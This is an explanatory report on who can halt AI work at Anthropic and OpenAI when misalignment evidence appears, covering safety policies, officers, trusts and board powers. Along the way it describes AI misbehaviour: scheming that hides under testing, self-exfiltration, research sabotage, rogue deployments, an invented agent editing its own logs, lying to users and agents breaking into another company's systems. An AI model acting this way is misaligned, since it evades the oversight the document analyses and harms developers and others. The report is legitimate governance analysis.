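# Who inside frontier AI developers can declare misalignment evidence decisive

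## What does it take to declare misalignment evidence decisive?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Before releasing a new model, their staff test what it can do and whether it behaves as intended. Sometimes a model turns out to deceive its users, work around its restrictions or pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Someone at the company then has to judge whether this is a fault to fix while work continues or a reason to stop.

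Evidence of misalignment is decisive when someone with the power to stop or withhold work treats it as sufficient reason to do so. A researcher can be convinced and correct, but the evidence is not decisive if nobody who can stop the work agrees with her. Whether evidence is decisive therefore depends on the strength of the finding, who holds which powers inside the company, and what happens while those people decide.

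### Misalignment and the evidence for it

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend and would not approve. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing service to get seats that other people already hold. The system fulfils a harmless request by unacceptable means. The paper distinguishes this from misuse, where a person deliberately uses a system for harmful ends. Safeguards against misalignment therefore have to monitor the model, rather than the user as safeguards against misuse do.

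Scheming is the form of misalignment that worries researchers most. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own models, defines scheming systems as those that "covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals". Such a model might behave well specifically when it is being tested, which makes evidence of its misalignment hard to get and easy to dispute.

Evidence of misalignment comes mainly from four sources. In behavioural tests, staff build situations that might tempt a model into bad conduct and record what it does. Audits of a model's internals examine its computations for signs of problems, such as deception, that its answers do not show. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or a second AI can monitor this reasoning. Finally, the company learns of incidents in use through user reports, staff complaints and activity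 logs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published policy on severe risks, includes all four, though it lists the study of internals and readable reasoning as safeguards more than as tests. Its examples of bad signs include a model that tries to escape its sealed computing environment and one that lies to appease a user.

### Three places to stop

A halt is a stop or delay in training, internal deployment or release. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. A developer may keep using a model internally after halting its release, or keep training the next version after halting internal deployment. Readers therefore learn little from news that a developer has "paused" a model unless they know which of the three it paused.

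Researchers define internal deployment differently. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged work inside a developer, such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The narrower definition, which covers only models that customers cannot yet use, suits the question of what a company can stop before release. The wider one is a useful reminder that the risks from internal use continue after release.

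METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before release, unlike cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that might sabotage research, copy themselves off the company's hardware or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion, all before any customer had seen them. Some of this could happen during training. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model working on AI research could corrupt safety studies, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successors' training data. Training is also the hardest step to reverse. METR points out that ending internal use ends the risks of that use, but a finished model can still be stolen.

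By 2026 there was some evidence to go with the argument. METR examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make one very robust. This was a pilot rather than an audit, and each company could have silently withdrawn partway through. More concrete evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused access to a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, its staff had seen failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed.

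Outsiders are badly placed to notice any of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where a drug company must send the American regulator its trial protocols and results before and during testing. California now requires developers to submit summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues note that the law does not specify what to disclose about the deployments themselves. A halt before release therefore depends heavily on people inside the company.

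### Five powers

Those people need several different powers, and a company can hand each one to somebody else.

For every developer, we can ask who holds each of five powers. The power to gather evidence covers running tests, reading logs and getting access to the model. The power to recommend is the right to put a proposal to whoever decides. Whoever has the power to decide determines whether work continues. Whoever has the power to overrule, often a board of directors, can reverse that decision. The power to stop work in an emergency lets its holder act immediately and justify it afterwards.

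OpenAI provides a "fast-track" for risks that develop quickly, under which its internal advisers process a report urgently and their chair coordinates with the company's leadership. This gets a recommendation to leadership sooner but, as written, does not let the chair stop anything.

An invented case shows how different people can hold these powers. Lena runs alignment testing at a company where 400 engineers already use its new coding agent. On a Monday, she finds that the agent edited the log of its own actions in 6 of 200 test runs. She has all the access she needs, and by evening she has sent the chief technology officer a report recommending a halt to internal deployment. He reads it, reasonably asks for a larger sample, and flies to a conference. The board can overrule his decisions, but he has not made one yet, and it does not meet for three weeks. Lena has no credentials to shut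 the agent down. On Thursday of the following week, the larger sample shows log edits in 31 of 1,000 runs, and the officer stops the agent.

Lena could gather evidence and make recommendations. Nobody in this story behaved badly or rejected her advice, but the agent kept editing the company's code for ten days.

### When nobody decides

Lena lost those ten days because of her company's default rule, which lets work continue until someone decides whether to stop it. Suppose the rules also said that an agent that tampers with its logs stays off until the chief technology officer clears it. Everyone would have the same powers as before, and the officer would still go to his conference. But the agent would be off for the ten days, and the engineers, wanting their tool back, would be the ones who kept calling him.

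This is why the default can matter more than who holds a veto. A veto has no effect until its holder learns of the problem, finds the time to act and is willing to fight over it. The default applies without anyone having to object, once someone has found that an event named in the rule, such as the log-tampering, has happened. It also determines which side has to persuade the other and which side is hurt by delay.

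Developers that have defaults write them into safety frameworks, which are their published policies on severe risks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce one, and four more did so later. Across the industry, twelve developers had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards if tests show a model has reached them. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for instance, is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

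OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets different defaults for what happens when no one reaches a decision. If a model has "Critical" capability, meaning that it opens a qualitatively new route to severe harm, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the default is to stop. Elsewhere, the framework lets the leadership decide without waiting for its advisers, who have no ability to "filibuster", so their failure to agree about an ambiguous finding need not delay a decision. These rules may change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version.

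Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, of February 2026, changed that default by dropping the commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, sets out the company's two reasons. First, a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to careless ones. Second, a company has a motive not to declare that a model has reached a threshold if doing so brings on expensive safeguards or a pause.

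That second reason is a serious objection to stopping defaults in general, because a strict rule can corrupt the finding that is supposed to trigger it. The objection is strongest when the people who make the finding are also the ones a pause would hurt. Having other people make the finding would be another remedy, and it would leave the default unchanged. Still, the old promise was probably weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund note that it had an escape clause in case competitors did not match Anthropic's safeguards, and they had already thought an actual pause unlikely. They came to view the new version fairly favorably, because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep.

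Most frameworks began with dangerous capabilities, which creates a further difficulty for anyone in Lena's position. The threats they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In METR's table of the twelve frameworks, only those from Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI have misalignment or loss of control among their headings. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, counts one sentence on alignment in OpenAI's original framework. The 2025 version discusses misalignment during internal deployment at much greater length, but a capability finding usually still has to come first. Among the "High" thresholds, the level below "Critical", only the one for cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment, and only for large-scale internal deployment.

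A capability finding is about what a model can do, and an alignment finding is about what it tends to do. OpenAI reported a capability finding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) when it announced that it could not rule out critical abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. The finding would have been the same for a perfectly well-behaved model. But a model might constantly deceive its testers without crossing any capability threshold. In that case a default attached to the threshold does not apply, and the evidence goes to whoever ordinarily decides.

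### Authority on paper and authority in use

Written rules can mislead about who is able to declare misalignment evidence decisive. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a paper about firms in general, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) separate formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". Shareholders have formal control over a board, but executives may control the board in practice, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

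Their model of this is simple. A boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is any good. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss knows the answer, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate knows, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blind could be worse. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

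where *B* is what her favourite project is worth to her, *α* is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to find things out. As long as *α* is above zero, an uninformed boss does better to say yes. The subordinate therefore gets his way in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases without any right to decide. Put in some made-up numbers, say a busy boss with *E* = 0.2 and a diligent subordinate with *e* = 0.9, and he effectively decides 72% of the time and she decides 20%. In the other 8% neither of them knows anything, and no project goes ahead.

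A chief executive with a dozen launches to supervise resembles the busy boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, where overload and urgency both shift real authority to subordinates. So a safety team that can only recommend may, in practice, settle most questions put to it. But this result may not apply to a halt, for two reasons. First, the boss defers only while the subordinate's aims are reasonably close to her own, and their aims are most likely to differ over a proposal to stop the company's most valuable model. Second, Aghion and Tirole assume that nothing happens when nobody knows enough to choose. If a training run were under way or an agent already at work, the work would continue in the 8% of cases where nobody knows enough.

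Formal authority is set out in documents, but real authority shows only in what people have done. If a board has never reversed a chief executive, outsiders can't tell whether it agreed with every decision or never knew enough to disagree. The most informative cases are disputes in which one person with some power wanted to continue the work and another wanted to stop it, because the outcome shows whose decision held.

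## Who decides at Anthropic?

Two people decide at Anthropic: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework. The board of directors normally learns of their decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body separate from management that elects a majority of the board. These rules come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February and amended it four times in under five months, so the details go out of date quickly.

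### From draft to decision

Anthropic makes these decisions through Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing to train and deploy them. It has promised to publish one every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a given date, as well as internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. A model that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualifies.

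Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. They describe the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk for each kind of threat, and explain whether they think the benefits justify that risk. Colleagues then criticise the draft, looking especially for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks some outside experts for comments. Everything then goes to Amodei and the RSO, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. They must then promptly send the board and the LTBT their decision, the report and the internal criticism.

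The internal criticism is probably the most useful item in that package. Without it, directors and trustees would know only what two executives had concluded, and would struggle to spot a bad decision. Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Until July it promised this to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a lightly redacted version. A fairly large group of employees would therefore know if an executive ignored the safety staff, though none of them has a vote.

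Of the five powers, the specialists have those of gathering evidence and recommending, while Amodei and the RSO have the power to decide. The board can overrule them under its general authority over the company, but the policy contains no procedure for an appeal. The policy also gives nobody an emergency power to stop work, which a chief executive hardly needs but a researcher who finds something alarming might.

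Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on a schedule. Suppose Lena, the invented tester whose coding agent edited its own logs, works at Anthropic and makes her discovery three weeks after a report comes out. The next report may be five months away. If Anthropic determines that the agent poses significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start only once it has made that determination, and this requirement does not oblige it to stop developing or deploying the agent.

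Lena's best hope is the RSO, who has to approve "relevant" decisions about development and deployment. The policy does not define "relevant", but interpreting the policy is part of the RSO's job, and the RSO could treat the log edits as grounds for a fresh decision. Until then, no rule in the policy requires anyone to turn the agent off. Anthropic may well have quicker internal procedures for a case like this, but the policy does not commit it to any.

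### When the board and the trust must agree

Amodei and the RSO cannot proceed on their own authority when they rely heavily on what Anthropic calls "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

If a new model had, hypothetically, a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe over the next year, and its customers would otherwise use a rival's equally dangerous model, withdrawing it would hardly reduce the world's total risk. But 1 in 1,000 is still a very high chance for a catastrophe, and the case for proceeding depends entirely on what a competitor is doing. If such reasoning plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can block the decision. This is the only veto over continuing work that the policy gives the LTBT.

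The exception rightly covers arguments based on rivals' bad behaviour, because a company could use them to excuse almost anything, and its executives are poorly placed to judge whether they are doing so. But somebody has to decide whether such an argument plays a major role, and the policy does not give that job to the board or the trust. In practice it presumably falls to the people who approve the report, so they would decide whether they need permission.

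They would not need it if they concluded that the risk was low in absolute terms. An optimistic estimate therefore lets them avoid the veto, even if they sincerely believe it. Outsiders can check the estimate to some extent. The research organisation METR studied a private version of the August report and other unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low.

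A weaker duty applies when Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and its argument relies only "partly" on its rivals' conduct. Its report must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and governments. If rivals' conduct plays "a major role" in the argument, two extra votes are required.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

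The RSO has six listed duties:

- proposing updates to the policy when needed
- approving relevant development and deployment decisions on the basis of the risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- overseeing the policy's implementation, including whether it has enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that the company may have broken the policy
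- making judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has a lot of responsibility for one person. The RSO helps write the rules, interprets them, applies them to particular models and hears complaints that Anthropic has broken them, although a director must also receive any complaint about the RSO's own conduct.

The policy assigns these duties to the RSO but does not name who holds the post. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a November 2026 statement in which McCandlish wrote that he leads "much of our safety work". He did not describe himself as the RSO, and leading safety work is a different role from approving a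 deployment. The policy does not specify who the RSO reports to or bar the RSO from holding another job.

Kaplan is also chief science officer, so he can understand the evidence without waiting for someone to explain it. But he helps lead the research that a halt would interrupt.

His position as a co-founder also has both an advantage and a drawback. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 242 million shares for Kaplan and about 245 million for Amodei at the end of September 2026. An RSO with that stake and history can argue with the chief executive in a way that an ordinary employee cannot. But he has nearly as much to lose as the chief executive if the company stops selling its best model. Anthropic requires its trustees to have no financial interest in the company but does not require this of the RSO.

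### Could the officer alone stop a model?

The policy's wording suggests that the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could block approval alone. Risk Reports go to "the CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer" for approval, which implies that both must agree. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic wrote "or" when it wanted any one party to be enough. For example, a public report counts as significantly redacted if the RSO, the CEO, the board or the LTBT judges that it is. The "and" for approvals therefore looks deliberate. Separately from the reports, the RSO's duties include approving deployment decisions.

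None of this gives the officer an explicit veto. Anthropic has no rule for what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, such as sending the matter to the board or keeping the model off until they settle it. It promises to maintain the post but gives the officer no fixed term or special protection from removal, so a chief executive who wanted a different answer might try to replace the officer. That would be awkward with a co-founder but much easier with a less senior successor.

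A refusal would also have more effect before a model is in use than after. If a new model's release needs the RSO's approval, withholding approval leaves it unreleased. But a Risk Report largely concerns models already in use, and no clause requires a model to be withdrawn because its report is unsigned. The RSO could therefore be better placed to prevent a launch than to end an internal deployment that began a month ago. This is unfortunate because much misalignment evidence appears only once people have started using the model.

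The RSO may also be able to block changes to the policy. The CEO and RSO propose changes, the board approves them, and the LTBT has a right to be consulted. Read literally, this means the CEO could not amend an inconvenient rule unless the RSO joined in the proposal. With the RSO's support, though, the CEO could change it quickly, because Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect and there is no notice period.

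### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) so that some people with power over the company would have no financial stake in it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust holds Class T shares, which earn nothing but let it elect and remove certain directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives the original schedule, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. By the time of its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic described the trust's directors as a majority of the board.

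Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave the trust several powers over information (Anthropic 2026). The trustees can now request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, the company's choice of reviewers needs their approval, and they are entitled to regular briefings. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict that trustees who know only what the executives tell them will usually have to accept the executives' view, whatever their formal rights. The new powers address this weakness, though it would be better if the trustees could choose the reviewers themselves.

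The trustees cannot order a halt themselves. They also cannot dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, because their authority works through the board. To stop a model against his wishes, they would have to persuade the directors they had already elected, or remove them and elect others. The board would then have to instruct Amodei to stop, and replace him if he refused. This could work in a dispute about the company's direction over the coming year, but it would have been too slow in Lena's case, because the agent would have kept editing code in the meantime.

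The trustees' power to replace most of the board may be more useful as a threat than in use, because it gives the chief executive a reason to listen to them. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it described the trustees' role as advising the board and leadership as well as choosing directors. Such advice leaves little public trace, so outsiders would probably never find out if Amodei dropped a plan because the trustees disliked it.

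People have disputed for years how secure the trust itself is. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* was an early sceptical post. Its follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined the company's charter before the share listing and reached a partly reassuring conclusion. On that reading, the Class T shares last until the trust gives them up, and until then the company cannot strip the trust of its powers. The post was less reassuring about a takeover, because the charter required only five days' notice to the trust before a sale or transfer of half the voting power.

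The 2023 design also contained a failsafe against the trustees. The Harvard forum's article explained that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. This was a reasonable precaution with an untried institution, but it also made the trust's independence depend partly on who held the votes, which changed with the share listing.

### What the share listing changed

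Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for selling shares to the public, appeared on 26 October. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, gave 19 November as the scheduled first day of trading. The LTBT keeps its majority of board seats under the new structure, but just before the offering closes, Anthropic issues a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors the LTBT does not choose.

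Each remaining co-founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express. Amodei and Kaplan each have one of the seven votes. Public investors share the other 49.9% of the votes with all other holders of voting stock, so they cannot outvote the founders even if they all agree.

The founders' share mostly protects a decision to halt. Shareholders angry about a delayed model could not elect directors to release it as long as the founders opposed the release. But the share doesn't help anyone who wants a halt that the founders oppose. The obvious route to such a halt is still the trust's majority on the board, and critics of the new structure worry about how secure that majority is.

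The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if enough employees side with them. Anthropic is creating Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain limited matters, for employees other than the co-founders. Relying on employees not to side with the founders could be a decent safeguard if they care about safety, but it would be a poor one in a dispute over whether to halt the product that makes their shares valuable.

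Mowshowitz also sees the trust as serving good governance more than AI safety. A trustee might be excellent at noticing conflicts of interest but bad at judging whether 31 log edits in 1,000 runs are a reason to stop. The power to commission an outside review partly makes up for this.

Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee too. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Version 3.4 of the policy refers only to the board as a whole and gives this committee no role of its own. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei,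 its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee.

The balance of power will shift again once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on.

### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

For its first two and a half years, Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause, which gave anyone who wanted a halt more to rely on than a share of the votes. The first version, published in September 2023, matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. According to Williams and Freund, the promise applied if Anthropic could not have the next level's safeguards ready in time.

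The promise lasted through 2024 and 2025, while the tests that would have triggered it became looser. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, replaced prespecified tests with a duty to argue that a model was still far enough from a threshold. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six and no longer required the board to approve tests in advance. Anthropic had practical reasons, since its best tests changed too often for the board to keep up and a three-month cycle left staff no time to improve them. The company also admitted lapses under the old rules, including a set of evaluations finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

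Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Version 2.2 narrowed the list of attackers that Anthropic had to secure its models against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

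On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to show how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. It conceded that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer included the promise to pause.

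### The delays that remain

Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delaying its work in two situations, described in an appendix on competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, the policy's term for those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

In one of them, Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match their overall standard of safety and delay its own work until it does. (If a competitor merely adopts one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy cheaply,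 Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.)

There is a large gap between these two situations. For example, three companies might be about to build highly capable models, with Anthropic and one rival being careful and the third company careless. Anthropic has no safe lead, and the careless rival lacks strong safeguards, so neither commitment applies. Doubt about competitors also releases Anthropic, because the commitments require clear or strong evidence about companies that have good reason to be secretive. Anthropic feared a race against reckless developers when it gave up the old promise, and it now has no commitment to delay in such a race.

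Misalignment evidence does not trigger the delays either, since both depend on a capability threshold, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Amodei and the RSO make the decision about misalignment evidence.

The threshold itself has a precise form, though applying it takes a lot of judgment. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers it crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, provided that automation is plausibly responsible and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, progress in that year is

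3 × 3 = 9 times

and at double the rate it is

9 × 9 = 81 times.

Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because doubling the work that goes in does not necessarily double the progress that comes out.

In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had crossed this line. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that an amendment to the prospectus on 10 November based this finding on the models the company expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment was about a single model, while the amendment was about where the company was heading. METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's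 July models were over the line.

It is hard to say whether the delays would apply here. Anthropic would need to have a highly capable model or be about to have one, and an expectation about future progress may or may not mean that one is imminent. The condition about competitors would also have to hold. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus presents automated AI research as the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A company that writes this does not sound confident of a safe lead. If the commitment's meaning is in doubt, the RSO has the duty to interpret it.

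### Discretion or a binding promise

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a careful company that stopped alone could hand the lead to careless developers and would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. It concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it gave up the promise because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

Its other argument is that nobody can write good rules this far ahead. Detailed lists of safeguards for future models proved too rigid, so the policy now calls for a convincing argument that a model is safe, without specifying how to make it. Later changes to the threshold for automated research support this view. The February version described the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. It was unclear whether this meant faster overall progress or more productive researchers, and Anthropic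 clarified it in April. In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again to exclude a case in which AI dramatically sped up research but other factors kept overall progress flat. A promise to stop work based on the February wording would have depended on a definition that Anthropic was still working out.

The critics' main complaint is about trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the new version broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lends this argument some support. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for one responsible practice or another, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. If a public commitment can attract recruits, some presumably came because of the promise to pause, and they cannot take back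 the years they have worked there.

Mowshowitz also objects that the new policy is built for flexibility. He expects it to influence what Anthropic does, but outsiders have little ground for saying that the company has broken a policy that permits almost any decision.

Anthropic replied in part with version 3.1, which made explicit that the company may pause whenever it sees fit. Few people would have disputed this, since no policy could have prevented a company from pausing its own work. Amodei goes further in his essay. He considers a general halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states would carry on, but he believes AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He points to occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. His assurance may be sincere,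 but it makes the leadership's belief the test of when to stop, so a researcher with worrying evidence would still have to change that belief.

Both sides can cite the November finding. Anthropic had argued that a company will avoid declaring a threshold crossed if the declaration forces it to stop. After the automatic pause was removed, Anthropic declared that it had crossed the most important threshold in its policy. It did so shortly before selling shares to the public, and based the finding on models it had not yet built. This is what one would expect if its argument were right. But the finding also burdened Anthropic much less than it would have under the old rules. It strengthened the case for security research, close logging of AI development and outside review, all of which the policy plans for at this level, but it did not by itself stop anything.

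On balance, Anthropic's argument about thresholds is stronger, because they are hard to write, but the critics are more convincing about power. In 2025, an RSO who thought the safeguards inadequate could point to a published commitment and leave the chief executive to explain why it did not apply, whereas under version 3.4 the RSO would usually have to persuade him.

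## Who decides at OpenAI?

At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decision. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of senior staff, gives him recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small committee of directors, oversees his decisions and can stop a release. Anthropic needs two executives to approve its risk assessments, so Altman faces one fewer check from his colleagues than Amodei does. But the SSC is a clearer check on Altman than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is on Amodei, because the Trust has only a narrow veto.

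OpenAI set out the staff procedure in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which it can rewrite. The committee's power to stop a release is harder to remove because OpenAI agreed to it in October 2025 with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could otherwise have opposed the company's restructuring.

### The rules in force

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, replaced it with version 2 in April 2025, and announced another rewrite in August 2026. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said it was making the change because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. A month before the announcement, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models,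 but the company said the rewrite was not only a response to the break-in.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, still appears to be in force. When OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* cited the framework and linked to the announcement of that version. At the end of September, the company was still "working on a framework to codify" its newer training practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

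In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI said it expected, but did not promise, to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update, so OpenAI handled its first Critical model under rules it had meant to revise by then.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) wrote "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

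### From test results to a decision

The procedure starts when staff run automated tests on a model. Each test has a preset score that, if reached, indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The staff put the results, and anything that might affect how to interpret them, in a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG.

The SAG can determine that the model has or has not crossed the threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", a slower investigation that might include expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies by an outside organisation. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities.

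Staff also write a Safeguards Report for a model over the threshold. It describes how the model could cause severe harm in the proposed deployment, which protections would prevent that harm, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for better evidence about the protections, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones.

The SAG sends all its recommendations to OpenAI Leadership, defined as "the CEO or a person designated by them", who "can approve or reject these recommendations". An appendix makes the same person responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". The framework does not limit whom Altman may designate or require OpenAI to publish the name, so outsiders may know that OpenAI approved a model without knowing who approved it.

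The procedure covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what AI can do. When it is unclear whether a model is covered, the SAG makes the final decision. The SAG also approves the descriptions of how each kind of catastrophe might happen, which the tests depend on. Although the SAG is an adviser, deciding what gets examined gives it some influence over what the chief executive will be asked to decide.

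### Who does the testing

In August 2026, a dispute broke out over whether OpenAI still had a team dedicated to this work. The company had begun recruiting a Head of Preparedness in December 2025, at a salary of up to $555,000 plus equity, to lead the framework and its tests. CIOL's *OpenAI Seeks Head of Preparedness as AI Risks Move Center Stage* (2025) quoted Altman warning that the job would be stressful and the new hire would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately".

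The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), relaying the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity, and that the company described the change as streamlining before a share listing. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

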